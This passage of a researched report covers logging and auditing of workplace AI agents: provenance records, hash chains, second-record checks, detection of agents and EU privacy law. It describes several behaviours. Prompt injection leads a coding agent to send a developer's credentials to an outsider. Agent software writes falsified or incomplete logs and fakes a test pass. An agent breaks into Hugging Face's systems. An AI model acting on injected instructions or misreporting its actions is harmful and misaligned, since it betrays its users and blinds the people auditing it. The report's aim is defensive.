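The conventions identify an agent by its ID, name and version, so a developer can see what software ran. TinyFish points out that an auditor also needs to know who authorised the agent to act and under what limits.

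### Security formats mostly stop at tool calls

Security teams have their own formats, designed for the SIEM. One is the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF), a shared format for events from different security products. Version 1.8.0, released in March 2026, added a profile for AI operations. According to lmodel's *Class: AiOperationProfile*, the profile adds two objects to records of API calls, database activity and processes. One describes the model, and the other holds details such as the protocol, role and session. Neither describes where the prompt's contents came from.

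The software security organisation OWASP builds on OCSF in its Agent Observability Standard. OWASP's *AOS tracing with OCSF* gives sample events in which a customer service agent queries a database. The events include the agent, session, model, tool, and the tool's inputs and outputs, but most of this is in a section called `unmapped`, because OCSF had no standard place for it.

The samples also list the agent, not a person, as the user. A search for the employee who made the request would therefore miss these events unless the company added the name. The only indication of the query's purpose is a free-text field that reads "User requested customer information". The event doesn't include the request, so an investigator can't check that statement.

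Microsoft's schema for agent events in Sentinel, its SIEM product, is still at version 0.1.0. The fields for the employee are optional. The tool fields cover the tool's ID, name, description and type, but not its arguments. A company could put arguments and provenance into the general-purpose fields, but other companies' detection rules wouldn't check those fields for them.

Several drafts are also circulating at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet:

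- Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, requires fields for the agent's identity, the type of action, its outcome and a trust level.
- An IETF draft on audit architecture aims to link the user's intent, any delegation to another agent, the authorisation and the action.
- An IETF draft from February 2026 defines a format for whole agent conversations.
- An IETF draft from December 2025 proposes five categories of security event. One is "semantic data lineage", which comes closest to context provenance.

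None of these is a standard yet. Sharif's draft expires in February 2027.

### Proposals that record where context came from

*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario that shows why a log should record provenance. A developer asks a coding agent to summarise reports of problems with a project. One report contains hidden instructions, and the agent reads the developer's cloud credentials and sends them to an outsider. Nobody notices for days, because the log shows only tool calls that look normal. It doesn't connect the report, the credentials and the outgoing message.

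Chen and colleagues found little research on this problem. None of the ten agent-security benchmarks they reviewed tested whether an investigator could trace an action or a saved memory to a verified source.

A sample log entry for one tool call links the session and user to a step in the agent's plan, the tool and its parameters, the permission the agent used, the policy decision and the result. It also gives trust labels to the call's input (`user-intent:trusted`) and output (`tool-output:workspace-scoped`).

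These labels are harder to assign than the example suggests. They follow the style of CaMeL, a system that keeps trusted instructions apart from untrusted data, but an ordinary browser assistant puts both into one prompt. Once the assistant has read a supplier's page, any later tool call might depend on the supplier's text, even if the employee's request also explains the call. A label based on a file's location can mislead too, because a file in a trusted folder may contain text from outside.

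A companion example for saved memories records the session, request, plan step and tool call that produced each one, so an investigator could trace a suspicious memory to a document the agent read months earlier. Chen and colleagues describe both examples as illustrations and say nobody should deploy them unchanged.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) presents and tests a recorder that logs, for each action, what the model proposed, which rules checked it, who approved it, what actually ran and what changed. It also logs the software versions, any delegation from another agent, and the context (the sources the agent retrieved, the earlier tool outputs it used, and whether it was working in a test or live system). Each retrieved source has a hash, a short code calculated from its contents. Changing even one character gives a completely different hash.

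Bindschaedler and colleagues planted failures in simulated agent sessions and tried to investigate them. In one test, they looked for the safety check that had examined a destructive command. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search of the fields in a structured log returned only the correct one. The structured log also showed which document had carried an injected instruction.

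The researchers chose the failures and the questions themselves, and compared their recorder with plain text logs instead of a mature logging product. The test shows that separate fields make a log easier to search, but it doesn't measure how much time they would save in a real investigation.

Recording all this took little time or space. Each event added a median of about 48 microseconds and used 512 bytes, compared with 272 for a plain log entry. But an event covers one action, so a list of every part of a long prompt would be larger.

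Two narrower proposals address what an agent reads:

- *ContextNest* (2026) logs each document that an agent requests, with its address, version, author, last edit and time of access. But an agent may request a document and never pass it to the model.
- *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) avoids this problem by recording the passages that actually entered the prompt and how many tokens each used.

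*Reasoning Provenance* also addresses the risk that an agent's log is wrong. Separate tools record the agent's MCP messages, shell commands and file changes, and a program compares these records with the agent's own log after the session. A company could make a similar check with tools it already has. If Windows file auditing shows that a browser assistant opened `contracts.xlsx` and the assistant's log doesn't, the log is incomplete.

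The proposals differ most in how much they record about the sources of the prompt:

| Proposal | What it mainly records | Sources of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry | Model calls, tool calls and document searches | Partly: document IDs, and tool results linked to calls |
| OCSF's AI profile | API, database and process events | No |
| OWASP | Agent steps, mainly tool calls | Not in the sample events |
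| Microsoft | Agent events in a SIEM | No dedicated field |
| Chen and colleagues | Tool calls and saved memories | Trust labels for tool calls; full origin for memories |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Agent actions | Yes, with hashes |
| *ContextNest* | Requests for documents | Yes, for those documents |
| *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* | An agent's work on a task | Yes, for retrieved passages |

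### A sample record for the invoice example

These proposals mostly track retrieved documents, but a browser assistant's prompt also contains open tabs, screenshots, notes and memories, any of which could include text from an outsider.

In the invoice example, suppose the fourth model call returns a request to open `contracts.xlsx` instead of the finished comparison. The log could contain this record, with invented values and shortened hashes:

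```json
{
  "task": "task-81",
  "user": "employee-417",
  "device": "laptop-417",
  "agent": "example-assistant 3.2",
  "model_call": {
    "id": "call-4",
    "previous": "call-3",
    "time": "2026-12-01T10:05:15Z",
    "model": "example-model"
  },
  "parts": [
    {"id": "p1", "kind": "instructions", "source": "installed software",
     "time": "10:05:02", "bytes": 14200, "hash": "9b1c...", "trust": "vendor"},
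    {"id": "p2", "kind": "vendor additions", "source": "vendor server",
     "time": null, "bytes": null, "hash": null, "trust": "vendor"},
    {"id": "p3", "kind": "tool definitions", "source": "installed software",
     "time": "10:05:02", "bytes": 18400, "hash": "e07a...", "trust": "vendor"},
    {"id": "p4", "kind": "standing instructions",
     "source": ["user settings", "Suppliers/notes.md"],
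     "time": "10:05:02", "bytes": 620, "hash": "41d8...", "trust": "mixed"},
    {"id": "p5", "kind": "memory", "source": "task-52, 2026-11-12",
     "time": "10:05:02", "bytes": 310, "hash": "c5f2...", "trust": "mixed"},
    {"id": "p6", "kind": "environment", "source": "device",
     "time": "10:05:02", "bytes": 180, "hash": "77ab...", "trust": "company"},
    {"id": "p7", "kind": "tab list",
     "source": ["https://portal.supplier.example/invoices/2291#lines",
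                "https://mail.company.example/inbox"],
     "time": "10:05:02", "bytes": 290, "hash": "0d93...", "trust": "mixed"},
    {"id": "p8", "kind": "user request", "source": "typed in side panel",
     "time": "10:05:02", "bytes": 76, "hash": "b86e...", "trust": "employee"},
    {"id": "p9", "kind": "model output", "source": ["call-1", "call-2", "call-3"],
     "time": "10:05:13", "bytes": 540, "hash": "2fc4...", "trust": "model"},
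    {"id": "p10", "kind": "page text",
     "source": "https://portal.supplier.example/invoices/2291#lines",
     "time": "10:05:06", "bytes": 9140, "hash": "a31f...", "trust": "outside"},
    {"id": "p11", "kind": "screenshot",
     "source": "https://portal.supplier.example/invoices/2291#lines",
     "time": "10:05:06", "bytes": 48000, "hash": "58e0...", "trust": "outside"},
    {"id": "p12", "kind": "folder listing", "source": "Suppliers/",
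     "time": "10:05:10", "bytes": 450, "hash": "f64b...", "trust": "mixed"},
    {"id": "p13", "kind": "spreadsheet", "source": "Suppliers/purchases.xlsx",
     "time": "10:05:14", "bytes": 7794, "hash": "1ca9...", "trust": "mixed"}
  ],
  "actions": [
    {"id": "action-4", "from_call": "call-4", "tool": "open_file",
     "arguments": {"path": "Suppliers/contracts.xlsx"},
     "approved_by": "rule: allow reads in connected folder",
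     "rule_set_by": "employee-417, 2026-10-08",
     "time": "10:05:19", "outcome": "success", "changed": "nothing",
     "result_hash": "d270...", "result_sent_in": "call-5"}
  ]
}
```

The record shows that nobody approved this particular action. A rule that the employee had set in October allowed it.

Opening the contract changed nothing on the laptop, but the agent sent the file's contents to the model provider in its next call. The `result_sent_in` field shows this. Without it, a log that recorded the action as a harmless read would not show when the contract left the device.

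The trust labels show who could have written the text, not whether it is safe. A part labeled "mixed", such as the spreadsheet or the agent's saved memory, may combine text from inside and outside the company.

The sample combines ideas from several proposals with some new ones:

| Feature of the sample | Origin |
|---|---|
| User, model and tool call, with arguments and outcome | Chen and colleagues |
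| Source and hash of retrieved content; approval; effects | Bindschaedler and colleagues |
| Time the agent read each source | *ContextNest* |
| Size of each part | Adapted from the token counts in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* |
| Trust labels; link from a result to the next step | Adapted from Chen and colleagues |
| An entry for every part, including tabs and screenshots | New in this sample |
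| The full address, with its fragment | New in this sample |
| An empty entry for text the vendor's server adds | New in this sample |
| Link from a standing rule to the person who set it | New in this sample |

The empty entry, `p2`, shows that the list is incomplete, because the agent can't describe what the vendor's server adds. If the agent's loop runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor would have to write the whole record. A company that buys its agents can ask the vendor for these fields.

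The sample leaves out the model's reasoning. OWASP and Microsoft both have a field for it, but Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude it because its form varies between models, it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and some providers may forbid customers from logging it. Written reasoning can't replace a record of the prompt, because the model generates the reasoning and may omit or misstate what led to an action.

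### How much should the log capture?

A company can choose among three levels of detail. A metadata-only log records identities, times, token counts, tool names and outcomes. The second level adds the source, size, hash and trust label of each part of the prompt, as in the sample. The third level, full content, adds the text and images themselves.

Suppose 1,000 employees each make 200 model calls a day, or 200,000 calls in total. If an average prompt is 100 kB, storing all of them takes 20 GB a day. A 2 kB provenance record for each call takes 400 MB:

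| | Metadata only | Hashes with provenance | Full content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size per call | 0.5 kB | 2 kB | 100 kB |
| Storage per day | 100 MB | 400 MB | 20 GB |
| Storage per year of 250 working days | 25 GB | 100 GB | 5 TB |
| What it can prove | The employee's agent opened a file at 10:05 | The agent opened `contracts.xlsx` after it had put the supplier's page in the prompt; whether a saved copy of the page text is identical | What the request, the page and the files said |
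| What it can't prove | What the model received | What the page said, if nobody has an identical copy | Which passage led to the action; what the vendor's server added |

All of this assumes that the log is complete and that nobody has altered it.

The sample would take more than 3 kB with full-length hashes. But most of its 13 parts were also in earlier prompts, so the agent could describe each part once and then refer to it by ID. That would reduce the average to about 2 kB per call.

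The same method reduces the storage needed for full content. The four prompts in the invoice example total about 317 kB, but storing each part once takes 100 kB. If prompts in other tasks repeated as much, the company would need about 6 GB a day instead of 20 GB. Storage is therefore a weak reason to avoid logging full content. A stronger reason is that the log would hold contracts, emails and personal data.

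Hashes avoid keeping a second copy of this material, but to check the page text in the sample, an investigator would need the same version of the page and exactly the same method of extracting its text. Many web pages change every time they load, so the hashes often wouldn't match even without tampering. Hashes are more useful for files and emails, which the company may already keep. They don't reliably hide short text, however, because someone could hash likely file names or requests and compare the results. A keyed hash, which also depends on a secret value, makes this much harder.

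A HashJack attack is an exception, because the provenance record stores the full address, where an investigator could read the instructions without the page's content. The same field could also expose a sign-in token, so the company has to protect even this smaller log.

For most companies, the best compromise is probably to keep a provenance record for every call, plus the text of the employee's request and of every part labeled "outside" or "mixed". The vendor's instructions and tool definitions make up a third of the sample prompt and rarely matter to an investigation, and the screenshot makes up almost half. Without them, the saved text comes to about 19 kB for the whole task, or 5 kB per call. If the invoice task were typical, this would add a little under 1 GB a day to the 400 MB of provenance records. However, the log would then lack any instructions that appear in a screenshot but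 not in the page's text.

With that log, an analyst could look for the reason the agent opened `contracts.xlsx`. The analyst would have to read the 9 kB of page text for anything that directed the agent to the contract, then check the notes, the memory and the spreadsheet the same way. Searching for the file name wouldn't be enough, because the folder listing includes the name of every file in the folder.

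## Who should keep the log, and who may read it?

Most agents write their logs under the employee's account, which makes it hard to be sure that a log is complete and unaltered. Other programs running under that account may be able to edit the log, add false events or stop the logging. A fault in the agent can also leave events out.

Agent Detector, the program for finding unapproved agents, has this problem. When an employee accepts its notice about such an agent, the program writes event 410 to the Windows log. Canale and Soulis admit that any process running as the user can write the same event. The event therefore shows that code ran under the employee's identity, not that the employee read the notice. They advise companies to trust only scan results that carry the identifier of SYSTEM, a Windows account that ordinary users can't run programs under.

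An agent's record of approvals is weak for the same reason. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example in which an agent emails a document to a press address after a click in its chat window. The agent logs the click, but the company's authorisation server, which issues permissions, has no matching approval. The company's policy requires one, so this single email disproves its claim that a person approves every external email.

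### Managed settings and immediate export

Centrally managed settings stop ordinary users from turning logging off or sending the log somewhere else. An employee with administrator rights may still be able to change those settings. The settings also can't ensure that a faulty agent records every event.

A regular signal helps a company notice when logging stops. Agent Detector writes a summary after every scan, even if it finds nothing. If the summaries stop while a laptop is in use, the program has probably broken or been removed.

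Exporting each event as soon as it is created moves it off the laptop before anyone can edit it there. Uber collects transcripts hourly, which leaves up to an hour for changes. Events still have to wait on the device when the laptop is offline. If the agent numbers its events, the collector can detect events lost in transit by looking for gaps in the numbers, but an event the agent never created leaves no gap.

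### What can a hash chain prove?

A hash chain links log entries so that later changes become visible. The idea is much older than AI agents, and *NovaFabric* (2026) traces it to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents.

*aiAuthZ* (2026), a proposal for controlling what agents may do, describes a typical version. The hash of each entry depends on its content, its number and the hash of the entry before it:

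hash of entry *n* = H(hash of entry *n* − 1, *n*, content of entry *n*)

Here H is a standard hash function. Three entries from the invoice example might look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the supplier's page | 0000 | 4a7e |
| 2 | Opened `purchases.xlsx` | 4a7e | c913 |
| 3 | Opened `contracts.xlsx` | c913 | 08bd |

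If someone later changes the file name in entry 2, the entry's content no longer produces `c913`, so a check fails. If the person also recalculates the hash of entry 2, the new hash doesn't match the previous hash stored in entry 3.

Someone who controls the whole log can recalculate entry 3 as well. The new chain is consistent, but it ends in a different hash. Only a person who has kept `08bd` somewhere else can tell that the log has changed.

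Deleting entry 3 is even simpler, because the first two entries still form a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026) therefore recommends storing the latest hash and the entry count outside the log.

*AuthGuard-R* (2026), a paper on robots controlled by language models, points out that the interval between these outside copies determines how much recent history someone could remove without immediate detection. If a company copies the latest hash every ten minutes, up to ten minutes of entries are at risk.

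A hash chain can't reveal an entry that was false from the start. If the agent had read a different page but logged the supplier's page, `4a7e` would be the correct hash of a false statement, and every later check would pass. The chain also can't reveal an action the agent never logged. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that their recorder protects the events it receives but doesn't guarantee that every event reaches it.

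A further weakness is that the company controls the log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that an append-only log (one that allows additions but no changes) still requires trust in the operator if the operator also runs the log. This matters when a company uses a log against an employee. Giving the log's latest hash to an outside service or to the employees' representatives would let them check that the company hadn't rewritten the log since.

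### Why does the log need a second writer?

Zhao shows why better protection of a single log isn't enough. An agent that sends two approved emails and logs both produces the same log as one that also sends a third email without approval and leaves it out. No test that reads only that log can therefore establish that every email had approval. Checking this requires another record that the agent doesn't write, such as the mail gateway's.

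In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with coding agents. They added a hash chain to aider's log and made aider's software write false logs. In 14 runs the software left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model never produced. The hash chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

A log can also omit entries without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used research agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. The logs of 19 of 28 runs with one model were missing replies rejected for this reason or one other, though each log looked complete.

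Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for comparing it with a second record. When Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 logs, human readers, by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals. Of the three language models they tested, the one that best distinguished altered logs from originals flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals.

The researchers then kept a separate record, outside the agent's control, of every message between the agent and the model, every process the agent started and every file that changed. A program compared this record with the agent's log to find omissions, which appeared only in the record, and fabricated or altered entries, which appeared only in the log.

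In the cleanest test, for which the researchers fixed the rules beforehand, this comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of 84 unaltered logs. An earlier test found 109 of 115 alterations but initially flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs. Adding exceptions for harmless differences reduced those false alarms to one, but the researchers wrote some of the exceptions after seeing the logs. A company should therefore expect to adjust the rules for each agent. All the runs were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the results don't show how well the method would work with browser assistants.

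The model provider's copy can serve as another check. For the 84 runs in the cleanest test, Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls, and each matched the separate record exactly. But a provider has no copy of an action that never reached the model, such as a final command whose result the agent didn't send back. Customers who choose zero data retention may have no copy to retrieve.

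The provider's copy can also be wrong if the agent's software sent the model false information. The researchers built a case in which the software changed a failed test result to a pass before sending it to the model. The record of model traffic contained the false result, but the record of processes exposed it all 11 times because it included the real test's exit code.

To collect both kinds of evidence, a company would need a recorder that runs separately from the agent. AgentSight, a Linux tool that links model traffic to system events, nearly does this for coding agents. Zheng and colleagues note that its underlying technology, eBPF, isn't limited to Linux, so similar tools for office laptops may be possible. The recorder needs high privileges and stores the same sensitive text as the agent, so the company has to protect it too.

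### What do business applications record?

Many companies already have a second log, kept by the applications their employees use. An email, payment or customer system typically logs the account, the time and the action. If an agent clicks "Send" in an employee's signed-in browser, the application normally records the employee as the sender.

In Zhao's example, an agent's signed log lists three external emails with attachments, but the mail gateway recorded four from the same account. Comparing the two records proves that the fourth email exists, but not who sent it. The agent may have sent it and left it out of the log, or a person may have used the account.

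Recording which program sent each message would help. This is easiest when an agent has its own identity and connects through an application's API, because the application can then log both the employee and the agent. An agent that works through the employee's browser session has no separate identity to log.

In the invoice example, the supplier's portal could confirm that the employee's account opened the invoice at 10:04. It wouldn't record the assistant copying the text of a page the browser had already loaded. If the assistant had instead clicked a button to dispute the invoice, the portal would have logged the dispute under the employee's name.

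### Can a website recognise an agent?

Websites can look for agents mainly by examining technical details of the browser and connection, or by measuring how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse. Two studies from 2026 tested both methods.

In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test website for booking flights, shopping and posting in a forum. They ran seven agents, including Claude for Chrome, Comet and ChatGPT Agent, 1,000 times each, and recruited 56 students for comparison. *Whose Agent Are You?* presents a similar system, MARK, and compares six agents, each run 30 times on seven short test pages, with 30 people and three traditional web crawlers.

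| | Wang and colleagues | *Whose Agent Are You?* |
|---|---|---|
| Technical details alone | F1 of 0.82 from browser details | 77% accuracy from TLS details; 82% from the headers of web requests |
| Behaviour alone | F1 of 0.999 | 100% accuracy |
| Both together | F1 of 1.00 | 100% accuracy |
| A harder test | On a task not used in training, F1 of 0.63 to 0.80 from behaviour and 0.93 to 0.97 from both | After only three requests, F1 just above 0.60 |

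Behaviour distinguished agents from people so well because the agents did little to imitate people. In the FP-Agent study, an agent's mouse pointer jumped straight to each place it clicked, while a person's left a continuous trail.

Both sets of near-perfect scores come from favourable conditions. The systems chose from a short list of agents they had already seen, and neither study tested later versions of those agents. In the MARK study, four of the six agents always skipped the last task, and the classifier could use the list of pages each visitor had opened. Some of its success may therefore reflect the layout of the test.

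The results are even less certain for a browser assistant on an employee's laptop. In Wang and colleagues' study, students used their own computers while the agents ran on a few test machines and cloud systems, so browser details helped separate people from agents. An employee and an assistant sharing a browser would probably have the same browser details. They may also take turns on the same page, which neither study tested.

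Existing defences did much worse than FP-Agent. When Wang and colleagues turned on Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots, the controls fully blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus, probably because it identifies itself. The comparison favours FP-Agent because it was trained on all seven agents.

A company could use behaviour to label probable agent activity in its own applications, but it shouldn't discipline anyone on the label alone. Some people fill in forms with password managers or accessibility software, which may also look automated. The label wouldn't show what the employee had asked the agent to do, either.

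### Can a website find out whose agent it was?

Recognising an agent as Claude or Comet doesn't identify the person using it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the affected website has a record of the agent's actions, while the model's vendor has the logs that link each session to an account. In 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and Hugging Face had each discovered part of the incident, and they established who was responsible only when they connected their investigations.

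Chocron and colleagues propose a way to match the two records:

1. An authorised investigator places a distinctive marker, such as a random reference code, in content the agent will read.
2. The investigator notes when the agent reads it.
3. The vendor searches its logs for the marker within a narrow period.
4. The vendor reviews the matching sessions, and can warn or suspend the account or give the result to the investigator.

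When the agent's operator wasn't trying to avoid identification, the search found every reference code the researchers put in a conversation. Web pages were harder because an agent's software may shorten them before the model receives them. When a language model shortened them, each of the eight best visible markers still got through more than 60% of the time.

The researchers also tested markers based on meaning, such as a combination of a page's purpose and writing style. These can survive rewording but produce false matches. When a match required any four of a page's five properties, the search found 96.9% of marked pages and wrongly matched 10.6% of unmarked ones. Requiring all five reduced these figures to 86.3% and 2.0%. If 10,000 unrelated sessions were active at the time and behaved like the test pages, the stricter rule would still wrongly match about 200 of them.

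A random code is therefore better for an ordinary incident. The proposal depends on vendors keeping suitable logs and agreeing to search them, and the researchers tested it on their own data, not a vendor's production logs.

A company could try something similar without a vendor. If its customer system displayed a different reference number each time a page loaded, an investigator could search the company's prompt log for one of those numbers. A match would show which agent session had read that copy of the page. The search would fail if the log contained only hashes.

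### How can a company limit what the log exposes?

Logged prompts can help an investigator, but they can also harm the people they describe. An agent working in webmail might put a colleague's sick note, a customer's bank details and a new password into a single prompt. The colleague and the customer may not know the agent exists.

The safest approach is to collect less. Agent Detector never reads prompts or the contents of files. It records the name of a setting that holds an access key, but not the key. This is enough because it only has to detect that an agent is present. Explaining an agent's actions would require logging more.

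Software can also remove secrets on the laptop before exporting the log. Agent Detector does this for access keys in known formats, passwords embedded in web addresses, and settings whose names suggest a secret. Like DLP rules, these checks would probably miss a sentence like "Maria is off until her operation", which contains health data but no number or keyword to match.

Plain hashes do little to hide easily guessed personal details, such as a date of birth. A laptop can hash every date in a century, roughly 36,500 of them, in a fraction of a second. A company that uses keyed hashes instead should store the key separately from the log.

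A hash chain exposes deletions, so *aiAuthZ* calculates the chain from a hash of the text instead of the text itself. The company can then erase the encrypted text after a set period, and the chain still passes its check. The record of each decision remains, and so does the hash, which is why a keyed hash is safer here too.

Encryption can also limit who reads what. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder encrypts the content of events by default and allows the company to disclose one event at a time. An investigator could open the page text that preceded a suspicious action without reading the rest of the employee's activity that day.

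### What do European data-protection and employment rules require?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to agent logs that relate to identifiable people. Canale and Soulis reviewed the rules for their own detector. A private company can typically rely on its legitimate interest in protecting its systems, but it must:

- collect only the data necessary for that purpose
- tell employees about the monitoring
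- assess the impact on employees beforehand if the monitoring is likely to create a high risk to their rights.

Public authorities need a different legal basis when they monitor as part of their official tasks. Consent is rarely suitable for any employer, because employees may not feel free to refuse. Clicking "accept" on a notice shows at most that the company provided information.

Canale and Soulis advise companies to assume they need an impact assessment even for Agent Detector, because its hourly results add up to a timeline of when someone works with an agent. A log of every prompt reveals far more, so the case for an assessment is stronger. The GDPR also gives health data extra protection, so a legitimate interest alone isn't enough to process it.

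National employment law can add duties. In France, an employer can't collect personal information about employees with a tool it hasn't told them about. A company with at least 50 employees must inform and consult its works council before it introduces technology that can monitor their activity. Any restriction on employees' rights must be justified by the work and proportionate to its aim. The French data-protection authority generally considers permanent surveillance excessive and expects employers to check whether a less intrusive method would do.

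These rules don't ban prompt logging, but they make it hard to justify keeping every employee's full prompts indefinitely. A company also has to tell its staff about monitoring if the security product runs silently. Other countries' rules differ, so an international company may need different settings for different offices.

### When does the AI Act require logs?

The logging rule in the EU's AI Act covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must help identify risks and major changes to the system, and support monitoring after its release.

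The rule doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, postponed it:

| Type of high-risk system | Examples | Logging rule applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems listed in Annex III | AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement or critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products covered by Annex I | AI in medical devices or machinery | 2 August 2028 |

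The National Law Review notes that the first group originally had a deadline of 2 August 2026.

Whether the rule covers an office agent depends on how the agent is used. It probably covers one that ranks job applicants but not one that compares invoices. A monitoring product that used AI to rate employees from their agent logs could itself count as high-risk.

Under the AI Act, a company that uses a high-risk system must keep its logs for at least six months, according to BAUER GROUP's draft compliance guide, *Record-Keeping*. But Article 12 requires records of events, not complete prompts. Zhao adds that it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent, or who should write them. The supporting technical standards were unfinished in September 2026. The Act therefore doesn't give a company a general reason to store everything its employees' agents read.

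### Should a company record everything?

A security team has good reasons to want full capture. It can't know in advance which sentence will matter, and a web page may change before an investigation starts. An instruction saved in an agent's memory may take months to cause harm, and a short-lived log would be gone by then.

Full capture can also protect the employee. If an agent opens `contracts.xlsx` because of an instruction on a supplier's page, the business records show only that the employee's account opened the file. The captured text of the page may be the best evidence that the employee did nothing wrong.

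Employees may object that the log records far more than security incidents. It could show what someone struggles with, when they work, and what they asked about their health or their manager. A company could collect it for security and later use it to judge performance. An intruder who reached the log would find sensitive material from many laptops in one place. Employees who feel watched may move their questions to personal accounts, where the company can't record them.

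The employee's case against permanent, widely accessible capture is stronger, because most of the text will never help an investigation. The security team's case justifies keeping some text for a short time. A reasonable starting point would be:

| Record | Who keeps it | Who may read it | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance and actions, without the text | A central system that the agent and the employee can't change | Security analysts | Six months |
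| Employee's requests and text from outside or mixed sources, after removal of known secrets | A separate encrypted store | An investigator, after approval from someone outside the security team | 30 days, or until an open investigation ends |
| Latest hash and number of entries | An outside service or the employees' representatives | Anyone who needs to check the log | As long as the log |
| Conversation stored by the vendor | The vendor | An investigator, with the same approval | As short as the contract and the law allow |

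The retention periods are a judgement, and a company that faces slow-moving threats or runs a high-risk system may need longer ones. Line managers should have no access to the log, and employees should be able to see the entries about themselves if the company accuses them of something.

Under these rules, an analyst investigating `contracts.xlsx` would first see from the provenance record that the supplier's page was in the prompt. The analyst would then ask permission to open the employee's request and the outside and mixed text from that model call. The employee's other conversations would stay encrypted.
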